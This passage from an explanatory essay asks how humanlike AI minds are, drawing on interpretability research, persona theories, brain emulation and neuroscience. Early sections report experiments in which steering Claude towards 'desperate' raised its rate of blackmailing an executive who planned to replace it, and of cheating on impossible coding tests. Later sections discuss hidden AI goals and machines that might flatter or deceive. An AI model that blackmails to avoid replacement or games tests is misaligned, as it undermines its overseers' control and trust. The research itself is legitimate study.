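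Whether the vectors affect the model's behavior matters more. The researchers tested this by "steering" the model, which means adding a vector to its internal state, or subtracting it, while the model is working. They first asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, as for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, which would increase its chance of being chosen over an equally rated activity from 50% to 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the rating by 303 points.

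Steering also changed how Claude behaved under pressure. One test was a blackmail scenario like the one in the J-space experiments, in which an executive is about to replace the AI assistant. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, which was less likely to suspect a test. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and adding the same amount of "calm" lowered it to zero. Adding "happy" or "sad" also reduced blackmail, so a bad mood alone doesn't explain the increase.

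In another test, Claude had to write programs that met impossible requirements. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. In one example, Claude was steered towards "desperate" and cheated without using emotional language. Compared with the blackmail result, this is better evidence that the vectors influence decisions as well as tone.

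Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and stress that having them does not imply that the model feels anything. They also found clear differences from human emotions. The same vectors represent the feelings of the assistant, the user and any fictional character, and they mostly reflect the current passage, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find a convincing one, though such a state may be unnecessary because the model can use information from earlier text.

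These results bear on whether a machine could have humanlike motives. Bostrom argues that almost any machine would have a reason to resist being switched off. But a machine that resisted only to achieve its goal would have no obvious reason to stop when someone made it calmer. Claude did stop, which is closer to how a frightened person behaves. Developers did not need to build in a fear of death for this to happen, because training on the large amount people write about it was probably enough.

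### A played character or a selected persona?

One response is that Claude was only playing a frightened character. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan and two co-authors, develops this idea by comparing a chatbot to an improvising actor who has no script and has not settled on a character in advance. At any moment, many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and the model maintains a probability for each. If a user restarts the conversation from an earlier point, a different character may emerge.

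In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan concludes that a model's behaviour is very humanlike on the surface but that what goes on underneath is "radically exotic". He argues that a simple chatbot that claims to want to survive is only playing a role, because it has no body, no personal history and no self to preserve. On this account the likeness is shallow, and a change of context could replace one character with another. But Shanahan thinks the likeness could become deeper. An agent that plays an assistant who sends emails really does send them, and a longer life and a lasting memory could narrow the gap between playing a self and having one.

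Marks and colleagues start from the same idea but expect a deeper and more stable likeness. In their persona selection model, a base model can simulate a huge range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The model represents the Assistant with the same internal patterns it uses for people in stories. For example, researchers found that several models already had, before post-training, an internal direction that separates the Assistant from less helpful characters. If this account is right, people can predict an AI assistant's behaviour by reasoning about its character, and its faults will have familiar causes such as resentment or ambition.

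Training on human writing also explains some odd behaviour. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody would train a model to claim this, but a human shopkeeper might well say something similar.

Other mistakes are not humanlike. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered first that this was incorrect, then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray a sensible character and failed, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a convincing chemist. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because humanlike behaviour counts in its favour and any other behaviour can be explained as a failed portrayal. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to say beforehand which mistakes a poor portrayal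 should produce.

They also leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system with goals. They describe a range of views, including these three:

| View | What has goals | How deep the likeness goes |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters, which the network simulates | As deep as the Assistant's own psychology |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses between them | Each reply is humanlike, but the choice of character may serve another goal |
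| Shoggoth | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons | Only as deep as the performance |

People in AI often draw a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. The picture suggests that the model has goals of its own behind the friendly assistant. What post-trained models write outside a conversation is evidence against this view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem as plain text, with no sign that anyone was talking to an assistant, it continued with computer code in which the request might have appeared. It behaved like a base model and showed no sign of goals of its own.

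In another experiment, the researchers wrote a user's message promising Claude Sonnet 4.5 a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, then let the model complete the user's sentence about the result. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The base model showed no such preference across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected how the model predicted the user's words. This result is harder to interpret. It might mean that the network has preferences of its own, or only that post-training changed its predictions more widely than developers intended.

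### Do humanlike thoughts need symbols?

A model trained on human writing might also differ from people in how it combines ideas. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought combines symbols by rules, as algebra does. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A mind built from symbols and rules will automatically understand both, whereas a neural network might learn one without the other. They concluded that the neural networks of their day were poor models of the mind.

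Griffiths and colleagues reply that networks now pass the tests that once made symbols seem necessary. The networks combine familiar ideas in new ways, for instance by proving in Shakespearean verse that there are infinitely many primes. About 67% of the sentences that the early model GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. With suitable training, networks can also learn a new rule from a few examples. People follow rules imperfectly, and networks sometimes match this mixture of rule-following and error better than a purely symbolic program does.

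They propose a division of labour based on Marr's levels, in which symbols and rules describe the problem a mind has to solve and something like a neural network carries out the solution. They admit that gaps remain. For example, a misspelling can make a model respond unsafely to a dangerous request. They point out that networks show these abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. People wrote most of this material, so it may have supplied the structure the network lacked.

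In 2023 Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argued that a symbolic "language of thought" is still the best explanation of human thinking. Much of their evidence came from vision, infants and animals, where symbolic structure can't come from reading. Bowers, at the University of Bristol, argued in *Psychological Review* in 2025 that the successes and failures of networks highlight the importance of innate knowledge for learning language. Networks that train on only as much language as a child hears do not yet have strong symbolic abilities, which fits this view. So a model may acquire a humanlike ability in a very different way from humans. Researchers can trace the model's internal steps to study whether it also uses the ability differently.

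### When less of the training is human

Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve a problem and a reward function scores the result. This rewards any method that works, whether or not a person would use it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it post-trained in this way without human examples of reasoning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%, but its written reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. For a later model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more humanlike but slightly reduced the model's accuracy.

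Marks and colleagues suggest that a model's human character might survive reinforcement learning because training tends to reuse what a network already has, and a network that can simulate people already has a flexible way to pursue goals. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. But they expect this reuse to matter less if developers greatly increase the amount of reinforcement learning, or train models for work unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. They noticed no weakening of the effect during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew a great deal, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

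Model-written text is another substitute for human data. It carries over much of what the earlier model learned from people, but can lose what is rare. Suppose 1% of people hold some opinion, and a new model learns only from 100 answers by an older model that reproduces this share exactly. The chance that none of the answers contains the opinion is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the opinion has disappeared, later models trained only on each other's output cannot recover it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of loss in 2024 by training a series of models, each on its predecessor's output. Other researchers found that keeping the original human data in the mixture largely prevents the loss.

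Machine-written text also changes which characters a model can learn from. When researchers started a sentence for Claude Opus 4 about its "secret goal", the model finished it with making paperclips, the standard example in stories about AI taking over the world. A 2026 study by Tice and colleagues found that adding more descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the training text made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of harmful ones made it behave worse. As more of the available text is written by or about AI systems, new models may base the Assistant less on people and more on earlier AIs.

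## Would copying the brain more closely produce a humanlike mind?

Language models became humanlike in some respects by learning from human writing, although physically they have little in common with a brain. Engineers could also copy the brain's physiology, hoping to reproduce a human mind. A perfect copy of a working human brain would presumably behave like the person it was copied from. But any real copy will omit something, and how human the result is depends on what is missing.

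### What ordinary networks leave out

A unit in an ordinary neural network passes on a number, but most nerve cells communicate in spikes, electrical pulses of about a thousandth of a second that a cell either fires or doesn't. A simple model treats the cell as a leaky bucket. At each time step it keeps a fraction k of its charge, V, and adds whatever comes in:

new V = kV + input

When V reaches a threshold, the cell fires and V drops back to zero. Suppose k is 0.8, the threshold is 1, and each incoming spike adds 0.6. Two spikes that arrive together bring V to 1.2, so the cell fires. If the second arrives five steps after the first, the first has decayed to about 0.2 (0.6 × 0.8⁵), so V reaches only about 0.8 and the cell doesn't fire. The timing of inputs therefore affects a nerve cell's output in a way that it doesn't affect an ordinary unit's.

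Brains also contain many kinds of cell. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted human brain cells into more than 3,000 groups by which genes were active in them. An ordinary artificial neural network has only one or a few kinds of unit. Quanta Magazine suggests that the brain's diversity could show engineers how to improve AI, though some of it may serve only to maintain living tissue.

A single nerve cell is far more complicated than a single unit in an artificial network, and can do more. It receives most of its inputs on branches called dendrites, which process signals on their way to the cell body. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues found that some human dendrites respond strongly to a moderate input and weakly to a larger one. This could let a cell respond to either of two signals but not to both at once, which one ordinary unit cannot do. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael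 London reported in 2021 that they needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed computer model of one cell from a rat's cortex. A large enough network of simple units can therefore reproduce much of what a nerve cell does.

Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin spread through brain tissue and change how whole circuits behave. Eve Marder and others showed this in a cluster of about 30 cells that controls a crab's stomach. The same wiring produces different rhythms depending on which chemicals are present, so the wiring diagram alone is not enough to predict the rhythm.

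A single step of the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models, also lacks the brain's loops. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* notes that a transformer has no internal sense of time. It labels each word with its position in the text, and it cannot wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada unless it runs a separate program. A transformer also multiplies one pattern of activity by another, which would be hard to do with nerve cells.

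Finally, an ordinary network has no body. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* stresses that brains evolved together with the bodies they control. The University of Southern California's USC Chan division describes a test in which AI systems struggled with moving dots and took them for constellations. Akila Kadambi, a researcher there, concludes that AI does not truly understand the world because it does not experience it. The test is weak evidence for this, because babies only two days old prefer dots that move like a walking animal to dots that move at random. At least part of the ability to recognize such movement therefore comes from evolution, not from experience of walking.

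### A brain that learns almost everything

The least literal way to copy the brain is to copy how it learns. In 2015 the writer Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is a universal learning machine. In his view, a rough initial layout, a simple reward function and a general method of learning are innate, and nearly everything else in an adult mind comes from experience. He contrasted this with the theory of evolved modularity, in which evolution equipped the brain with many specialised mechanisms, such as one for recognising faces and another for language.

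His best evidence came from rewired brains. In 2000 Jitendra Sharma and colleagues reported redirecting nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use the area to see, though less sharply than normal. Similarly, some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, and brain scans show that they process these echoes in areas that sighted people use for vision.

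Cannell also argued that the genome is too small to specify an adult mind. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (2026) says the human brain has about 100 billion neurons connected by 100 trillion synapses. Identifying one of 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so a list of where each synapse leads would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, so the list would be about 600,000 times too long to fit.

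This rules out an innate list of connections, but not innate abilities. A short rule can build an elaborate structure, and a foal can walk within hours of birth. Critics of Cannell also pointed out that the same brain areas do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one area can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces. Cannell replied that an area may become visual because it is closest to the input from the eyes, and that damage to an area also damages whatever it has learned. Both replies are plausible, but they make the theory hard to test with ordinary brains. The ferrets are better evidence, although they show only that one sensory area can take over from another.

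If Cannell is right, an AGI could by default develop a mind similar to ours, because it would use similar learning methods on similar data. He wrote this seven years before ChatGPT and anticipated how humanlike language models' conversation would become. But he made an exception for the reward circuitry, which he accepted was innate. If motives depend mainly on that circuitry, a machine could learn as people do and still have quite different motives.

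### Drives that steer the learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has built a detailed theory around this exception. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that steers it. The learning part includes the cortex and makes up most of the brain. At birth it has no useful knowledge, like an untrained network. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, small and ancient structures with specific reactions and drives built in by evolution. They supply the reward function, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good.

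Babies' interest in faces illustrates how the two parts might work together. John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that a simple innate mechanism outside the cortex makes newborns look at anything with roughly the pattern of a face. The cortex then receives many views of faces and learns to tell one face from another. Evolution would have to specify only a crude detector, because the cortex would learn the rest from experience.

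According to Byrnes, all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the steering part. He argues that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play several board and video games, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero, and would not start to fight for justice. He also cites evidence from rodents, in which researchers have found small groups of hypothalamic cells that control aggression and others that control care for the young. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's group switched on one such group in male mice that would normally attack pups, and the males groomed the pups instead.

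An invented example shows why the same learner with a different reward function would lack human concern for others. Suppose a machine can finish a job recklessly, which gets more done but hurts a bystander, or carefully, which hurts nobody. Its reward function is

reward = work done + s × effect on others

where s is the strength of its social drive.

| Option | Work done | Effect on others | Reward if s = 1 | Reward if s = 0 |
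|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 10 | −8 | 2 | 10 |
| Careful | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The machine learns to be careful when s = 1 and reckless when s = 0. It predicts the bystander's injury equally well in both cases, so more intelligence or a better model of human feelings would not change its choice. The social drive must also be strong enough, because the machine is still reckless whenever s is below 0.375.

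Byrnes therefore expects that a machine with a brainlike way of learning could be callously indifferent to people. Programmers could replace the human drives with anything they liked, and he says nobody yet knows what they should choose. If they rewarded the machine for human approval, for instance, it might learn to flatter or deceive.

Human drives are also hard to copy, because no one understands how they attach to learned ideas. Evolution could build a circuit that reacts to the sound of crying, but could hardly build one for a colleague's embarrassment, because each brain learns that concept and stores it in its own way. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, discusses this problem in Dwarkesh Podcast's *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, and thinks the brain's secret lies in its reward functions, not its architecture. One possible explanation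 is that part of the brain learns to predict innate reactions. After a spider on the skin has made someone flinch, that part would learn to predict a flinch from the mere thought of a spider, attaching the drive to the idea.

The main dispute is whether the cortex starts with no knowledge. Byrnes thinks it does, and he lists the psychologist Steven Pinker and most evolutionary psychologists among those who would strongly disagree. If they are right, some of our concern for others may be built into the cortex, and engineers who copied the cortex in enough detail would copy some of that concern. If Byrnes is right, copying the cortex would reproduce none of it. Either way, his argument about reward applies to engineers who borrow only the brain's method of learning.

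Claude and other language models may look like counterexamples, since they often behave considerately without having a hypothalamus. Byrnes answers that their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating human text, which is very different from how people learn. This distinction is reasonable, but engineers could combine the two methods by training a brainlike learner on human writing first. We don't know whether the considerate behavior it learned from that writing would last through years of learning from a different reward function.

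Byrnes is less worried about the missing body. He mentions Christopher Nolan (1965–2009), an acclaimed author and poet despite lifelong quadriplegia, and says engineers could give a machine a virtual body or simulated hormones if intelligence turned out to need them. Nolan still had a living body, so his case is better evidence about intelligence than about feelings.

### Networks trained on brain recordings

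Engineers can train a network to reproduce the brain's activity without working out the brain's principles. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) describe brain foundation models as general-purpose systems that learn from large collections of brain data, such as fMRI scans or electrical recordings from the scalp, and then adapt easily to new tasks. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), organizations including Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink released or began building such models of human or mouse brains in 2026.

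One of the most successful brain simulations is a "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex. Weiler explains in *Building AI simulations of the human brain* that Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained it on the activity of neurons in mice watching action films. It can predict how those neurons will respond to films the mice have never seen. It also predicted some anatomical features of the cells, such as their type, though nobody had trained it to do so.

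In November 2026 the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity will also explain how the brain works, and whether such an explanation requires a model of the body. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* describes the worry that a network with a vast number of parameters may never yield a compact explanation. By comparison, one can use Newton's laws to explain to a child why they spin faster on a chair when they pull in their arms.

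A lack of explanation need not prevent people from making a humanlike machine, just as a person can copy a recipe without knowing any chemistry. The question about the body matters more, since even vision depends on what the body is doing. Neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond much more strongly to the same picture when the mouse is running than when it is standing still. The digital twin therefore needs the mouse's running speed and pupil size as inputs, as well as the film. Because it has no body and no reason to run, it reproduces part of what a mouse's brain does without having any of the mouse's desires.

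Human recordings are also much coarser. In an fMRI scan, a block two millimetres across contains more than 100,000 neurons, each of which could fire many times between readings. Scanning people for 1,000 hours, with a reading every 1.5 seconds from each of 100,000 blocks, would produce 2.4 × 10¹¹ numbers, about 400 times fewer than the synapses in one brain. Many different networks could fit such data equally well, and some would behave very differently from humans in situations the scans did not cover.

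A less ambitious method, which Toneva (2026) calls brain-tuning in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, adjusts a language model to match brain recordings. In an earlier study, Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Toneva tuned speech models on scans of people listening to stories. The models became better at predicting brain activity and at several tasks that depend on meaning. This suggests brain data can make a network's representations somewhat more human, but whether it can do the same for motives remains an open question.

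In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) consider humans an attractive model for safe AI because people cope well with unfamiliar conditions and explore the world safely. Their proposals include tuning AI systems on brain data and imitating the brain's architecture. But humans also start wars and commit fraud, so a more faithful copy of the brain would not be safer in every respect.

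### Copying the wiring

The most literal approach begins with a connectome, a map of the nerve cells in a brain and the connections between them. Researchers cut the brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each cell from slice to slice. Some hope this will lead to whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would.

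In 1986, a roundworm with 302 neurons became the first animal with a nearly complete connectome. Four decades later, researchers still cannot reproduce its full behaviour. In 2024, a team in China simulated 136 of its neurons in detail and used them to steer a simulated body towards food. A year earlier, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and found that its wiring poorly predicted which others would respond. One reason was that some chemical signals travel outside the synapses, so they don't appear in the connectome.

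The fruit fly has a much larger brain. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used an earlier version of this connectome to model about 127,000 neurons. They modeled every neuron as the leaky bucket described above, with the same settings. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and used the chemical a neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. When they activated the model's sugar-tasting neurons, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts also became active. About nine-tenths of the predictions they checked against real flies were correct.

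That is impressive for such a simple model, and it suggests that wiring alone explains a good deal of a fly's reflexes. But the model does not learn or get hungry, and it does nothing unless someone stimulates it. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of this type to a simulated fly body that could walk, groom and feed. The brain model influenced which of these the fly did, while separate controllers supplied by engineers moved the legs. A viewer could easily credit the connectome with more of the behaviour than it produced.

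Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues took a different approach to modeling the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. They knew from the connectome which cells connect, but not the properties of each cell or the exact strength of each connection. They filled these gaps by training the network to detect motion in film clips. The trained model had about 45,000 neurons, and its activity agreed with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies. Knowing what a circuit is for can therefore make up for some missing biological data. It is harder to see how to do this for a whole human brain, since nobody can specify a single task for which it evolved.

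In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 84,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The researchers had already recorded the activity of many of the same cells while the mouse watched films, so they could compare wiring with function. They found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other. In November 2025 another team announced that it had simulated a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The team had no complete wiring map, so it used typical cell properties and connection patterns.

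| Brain or part of a brain | Neurons | Synapses | What a model reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | about 7,000 | Steering towards food |
| Fruit fly brain | 139,255 | about 50 million | Some feeding and grooming circuits |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | about 84,000 | 523 million | Responses to films, in a model trained on recordings |
| Whole mouse cortex, simulated | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | General patterns of activity |
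| Human brain | about 86 billion | about 100 trillion | No whole-brain emulation exists |

When researchers at Harvard and Google mapped roughly one cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain, which has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would need about 1.7 million petabytes. AI could make the tracing and storage much cheaper, and *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) says one lesson of the past decade is that people are very bad at predicting exponential technology. But a better microscope would still not show how each synapse changes with experience, and an emulation needs this information to learn.

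### Why a partial copy may be less human

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap to whole brain emulation in 2008 that grades success in steps. Slightly simplified, they are:

| Level of success | What researchers would have |
|---|---|
| Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components and how they interact |
| Complete scan | A detailed three-dimensional image of a brain |
| Brain database | A record of the components in that scan and their connections |
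| Functional brain emulation | A simulation with basic brain activity, such as sleep and waking states |
| Species-generic emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| Individual emulation | Activity more like that of the scanned brain than of any other |
| Social role-fit emulation | A system that people accept in a human role, such as a job |
| Mind emulation | The same kind of conscious experience as the original |
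| Personal identity emulation | A genuine continuation of the original person |

FlyWire has produced a brain database for the fly, and the models built from it have reached part of the next level. No one has produced a species-generic emulation of any animal. A species-generic emulation of a human would already be an AGI with human drives, though it would not resemble any particular person.

The lower levels come with no such guarantee. Some parts of the brain matter far more than their size suggests, so a copy may not become steadily more human as engineers add more of the brain. The hypothalamus makes up only about 0.3% of the brain's volume, but if Byrnes is right, a copy that included everything else could learn, plan and talk but would lack many of the drives that make people care about each other. A copy of only the cerebellum, which mainly helps to coordinate movement, would have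 about 80% of the brain's neurons but might have no thoughts.

Engineers are also likely to copy the brain's learning methods before its motives, because a powerful learning method is valuable to any AI company, while a simulated need for friendship is not obviously valuable. Bostrom warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that work on brain emulation might first produce a machine that uses some of the brain's methods but lacks its motives. Such a machine could be more capable than today's systems and have less humanlike motives than a language model trained entirely on human writing.

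A copy could also include every brain region but simplify each one too much. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a real-time emulation would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second if simulating spikes and connections were enough, but 10²⁵ if it also had to simulate the chemistry inside cells. The ten-million-fold gap reflects how little anyone knew about which details matter. An emulation that got the connections right but the effects of dopamine wrong might resemble a person with a severe illness, or it might not work at all.

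Even an accurate emulation could become less humanlike over time. If it ran a thousand times faster than a brain, waiting a day for a visitor would feel like waiting nearly three years. It could also be copied, paused or edited, which no human mind has experienced. It would start out with human motives, but these circumstances might soon give it unusual ones.

### Engineers who left the brain behind

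Many AI engineers see no need to copy the brain more closely. The transformer, the basis of today's language models, replaced recurrent networks, which have loops like those in the brain. *The brain holds no exclusive rights* predicts that AI and neuroscience will keep diverging, because digital computers can easily perform operations that neurons can't. It also makes a good point that a connectome, a map of the brain's connections, may not be enough to explain how the brain works. Developers know every connection and weight in ChatGPT but still lack a deep understanding of how it works.

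That is a strong argument against expecting a connectome to explain the mind, but a weaker one against emulation. Anyone with a model's complete weights and the program that runs it can copy the model perfectly without understanding either. But a connectome is more like a list of which units connect, with most of the weights missing and no program to run it.

The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start* (2026), an interview with David Sussillo, also describes the two fields as diverging. Sussillo is a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs and also has a post at Stanford. According to the article, AI should help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still yield insights for AI in the long term. If so, the success of transformers shows only that engineers could get this far without copying the brain. Companies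 have also built their chips and software around transformers, so a more brainlike design would have to be much better before anyone switched to it.

The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) reports a citation analysis that found a real and growing connection between the two fields. Citations are an imperfect measure, since a researcher can cite a paper about the brain without using its ideas.

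Transformers may also be more brainlike than they look. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, argues that they are the best available computational models of language and reasoning, and might be unrecognized models of the brain. James Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens provided some mathematical support for this in 2022. They showed that a transformer with a modified way of encoding position closely resembles existing models of the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, and that it develops units like grid cells. In Marr's terms, engineers may have unintentionally copied part of the brain's method without copying its hardware.

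### Would a copy have experiences?

The neuroscientist Anil Seth raises a different objection, which concerns only consciousness. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he challenges the assumption that the right computation is enough to produce experience. A computer separates software from hardware, so the same program can run on many machines, but Seth argues that a brain has no such division. For example, some neurons seem to fire to clear waste products from their own metabolism, and a silicon part could replace them exactly only if it had a metabolism too.

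He suggests that consciousness may depend on life. On his account, perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, and the most basic guesses are about the state of the body, because the brain's main function is to keep the body alive. Emotions are how these guesses feel, and they reflect whether things are going well or badly. A computer has no body to keep alive, so it would lack the basis for such feelings.

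Even a perfect simulation of a brain might therefore feel nothing. A simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, and Seth thinks a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness is a kind of computation. Those who believe it is can reply that simulating some things produces the real thing. A simulated calculator gives real answers, and a simulated brain that designed a bridge would have produced a real design. The rain analogy therefore doesn't settle whether experience is more like wetness or arithmetic. Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that his is a minority view.

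Seth's objection doesn't affect whether an emulation would be intelligent, which he treats as a separate question. An emulation could also still act on human motives, if those consist in what a system pursues and avoids. It could say and do everything a person mourning a friend would and still, on Seth's view, feel no grief. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap allows for this by listing mind emulation separately from success in a social role.

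Seth does not rule out artificial consciousness, and he thinks it more likely in systems closer to living matter. He worries more about brain organoids than about new language models. Organoids are small brainlike structures that researchers usually grow from human stem cells. An organoid made this way has human genes and living human neurons, which makes it physically closer to us than any computer, but it cannot do any of the intellectual work that defines AGI.

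## Can anyone predict how humanlike a system will be?

Experiments so far suggest that researchers can predict many broad features of a network before training it, but not the fine detail, and that they are still poor at predicting its character. This falls between two incompatible claims people make about AGI: that it will be alien, and that nobody can know how human it will be until it exists. If nobody can know that in advance, nobody can know that AGI will be alien. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, attributes a version of the first claim to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect AIs built with anything like current techniques to end up with a tangle of strange drives.

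### Five causes that work together

At least five things could make a system more or less humanlike: its architecture (the kinds of units it has and how they connect), its training data, its reward function, its body and surroundings, and chance. Chance matters because a network starts with random weights and is usually trained on examples in random order. A number called the seed determines both.

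Of these causes, architecture, at least, is not enough on its own to predict how humanlike a system will be. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with identical architectures on an invented language about a board game. One learned to predict the next word and another learned to judge whether a sentence was grammatical. Both did well, but the correlation between how they arranged the same sentences internally was only about 0.08, where 1 would be a perfect match.

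They also scanned the brains of 102 adults who were learning the language by judging sentences and finding out whether their judgments were right. The network that predicted words matched the brain patterns common to these learners better than the other network did, even though the other network's task was more like what the learners did. Someone predicting from the tasks would probably have picked the wrong network. However, the networks also received different inputs during training, so their tasks may not be the only cause of the difference.

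The effect of one cause also depends on the others. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning works largely by selecting among strategies already present in a language model's training text, and that it can teach the model to use different strategies for different problems. The same reward function could therefore produce different habits in models trained on different text. Because the two causes interact, no separate share of a model's humanness can be assigned to its reward function.

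Carlsmith makes a similar point about motives. Evolution favoured animals that left many descendants, but those animals had no concept of leaving descendants, so it could not become their goal. A language model, by contrast, has probably learned concepts such as honesty from human text before post-training begins, so that later training can build on them.

Body and surroundings are the hardest of the five to assess, since most of today's leading models have no body.

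### Brains and culture

A table can separate two of the possible causes, exposure to human culture and a brain like ours (one made of nerve cells in much the same arrangement).

| | Much human cultural input | Little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Brain much like ours | Ordinary people; apes raised by people | – |
| Brain unlike ours | Language models | Game players trained only by self-play |

Language models can discuss grief and tell jokes, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. This suggests that human culture can make behaviour humanlike without a human brain. Apes raised by people did not develop human abilities, which suggests that culture needs a suitable learner. Yet apes seem to fear injury and form attachments whether or not people raise them, which fits Byrnes's view that such drives come from innate parts of the brain. One might conclude that most of what a mind can talk about comes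 from culture, while most of its drives come from the brain.

Four cases cannot establish this, partly because they differ in too many other ways. A large language model trains on more words than an ape could hear in a thousand lifetimes. AlphaGo Zero was trained only to play Go, which may be why it can't converse, rather than because it learned without human examples. Humans also influenced it indirectly, since people invented Go. The classification of the apes is debatable too, because they would belong with the language models if "like ours" meant a fully human brain.

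The empty cell, for people who grew up without culture, is a further problem. Suppose people score 10 for humanlike conversation, language models 6 and self-taught game-playing programs 0. Among those with cultural input, having a human brain adds 4 points. A person who grew up without culture would score 4 if the brain adds the same amount in that case, but 0 if it helps only when there is a culture to learn from. The scores in the other cells are consistent with both possibilities, and no one could ethically run the experiment. The nearest cases are children such as Genie, whom Los Angeles authorities found in 1970 after she had spent years in isolation. She never learned normal grammar, but she had also suffered severe abuse, so her case does not isolate the effect of culture.

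Even a full table would cover only two of the five causes. Covering all five, with just two settings each, would mean comparing 32 combinations.

### Same scores, different insides

Chance is easier to study, because researchers can train the same network repeatedly and change only the random seed. For *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (2020), Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies labelled between 84.4 and 85.9% of pictures correctly, so their scores showed little difference between them.

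The researchers then showed each copy 1,000 pictures and measured how far apart it placed every pair, which gave 499,500 distances per layer. They compared two copies by squaring the correlation between their distances:

consistency = r²

The copies agreed closely in the first layer, but consistency fell to 44% in the last. That is about as low as when the researchers trained networks on separate sets of pictures from the same categories. Consistency fell to only 71% in a second design, and the lowest figure was 62% in AlexNet, a classifier that neuroscientists often compare with brains.

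The copies differed mostly in how they represented individual pictures, not categories. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the pictures in each category and compared only the ten averages, consistency in the last layer rose from 44% to 88%. Training a network to tell cats from dogs makes it separate the two groups, but only loosely constrains how it arranges the pictures of cats.

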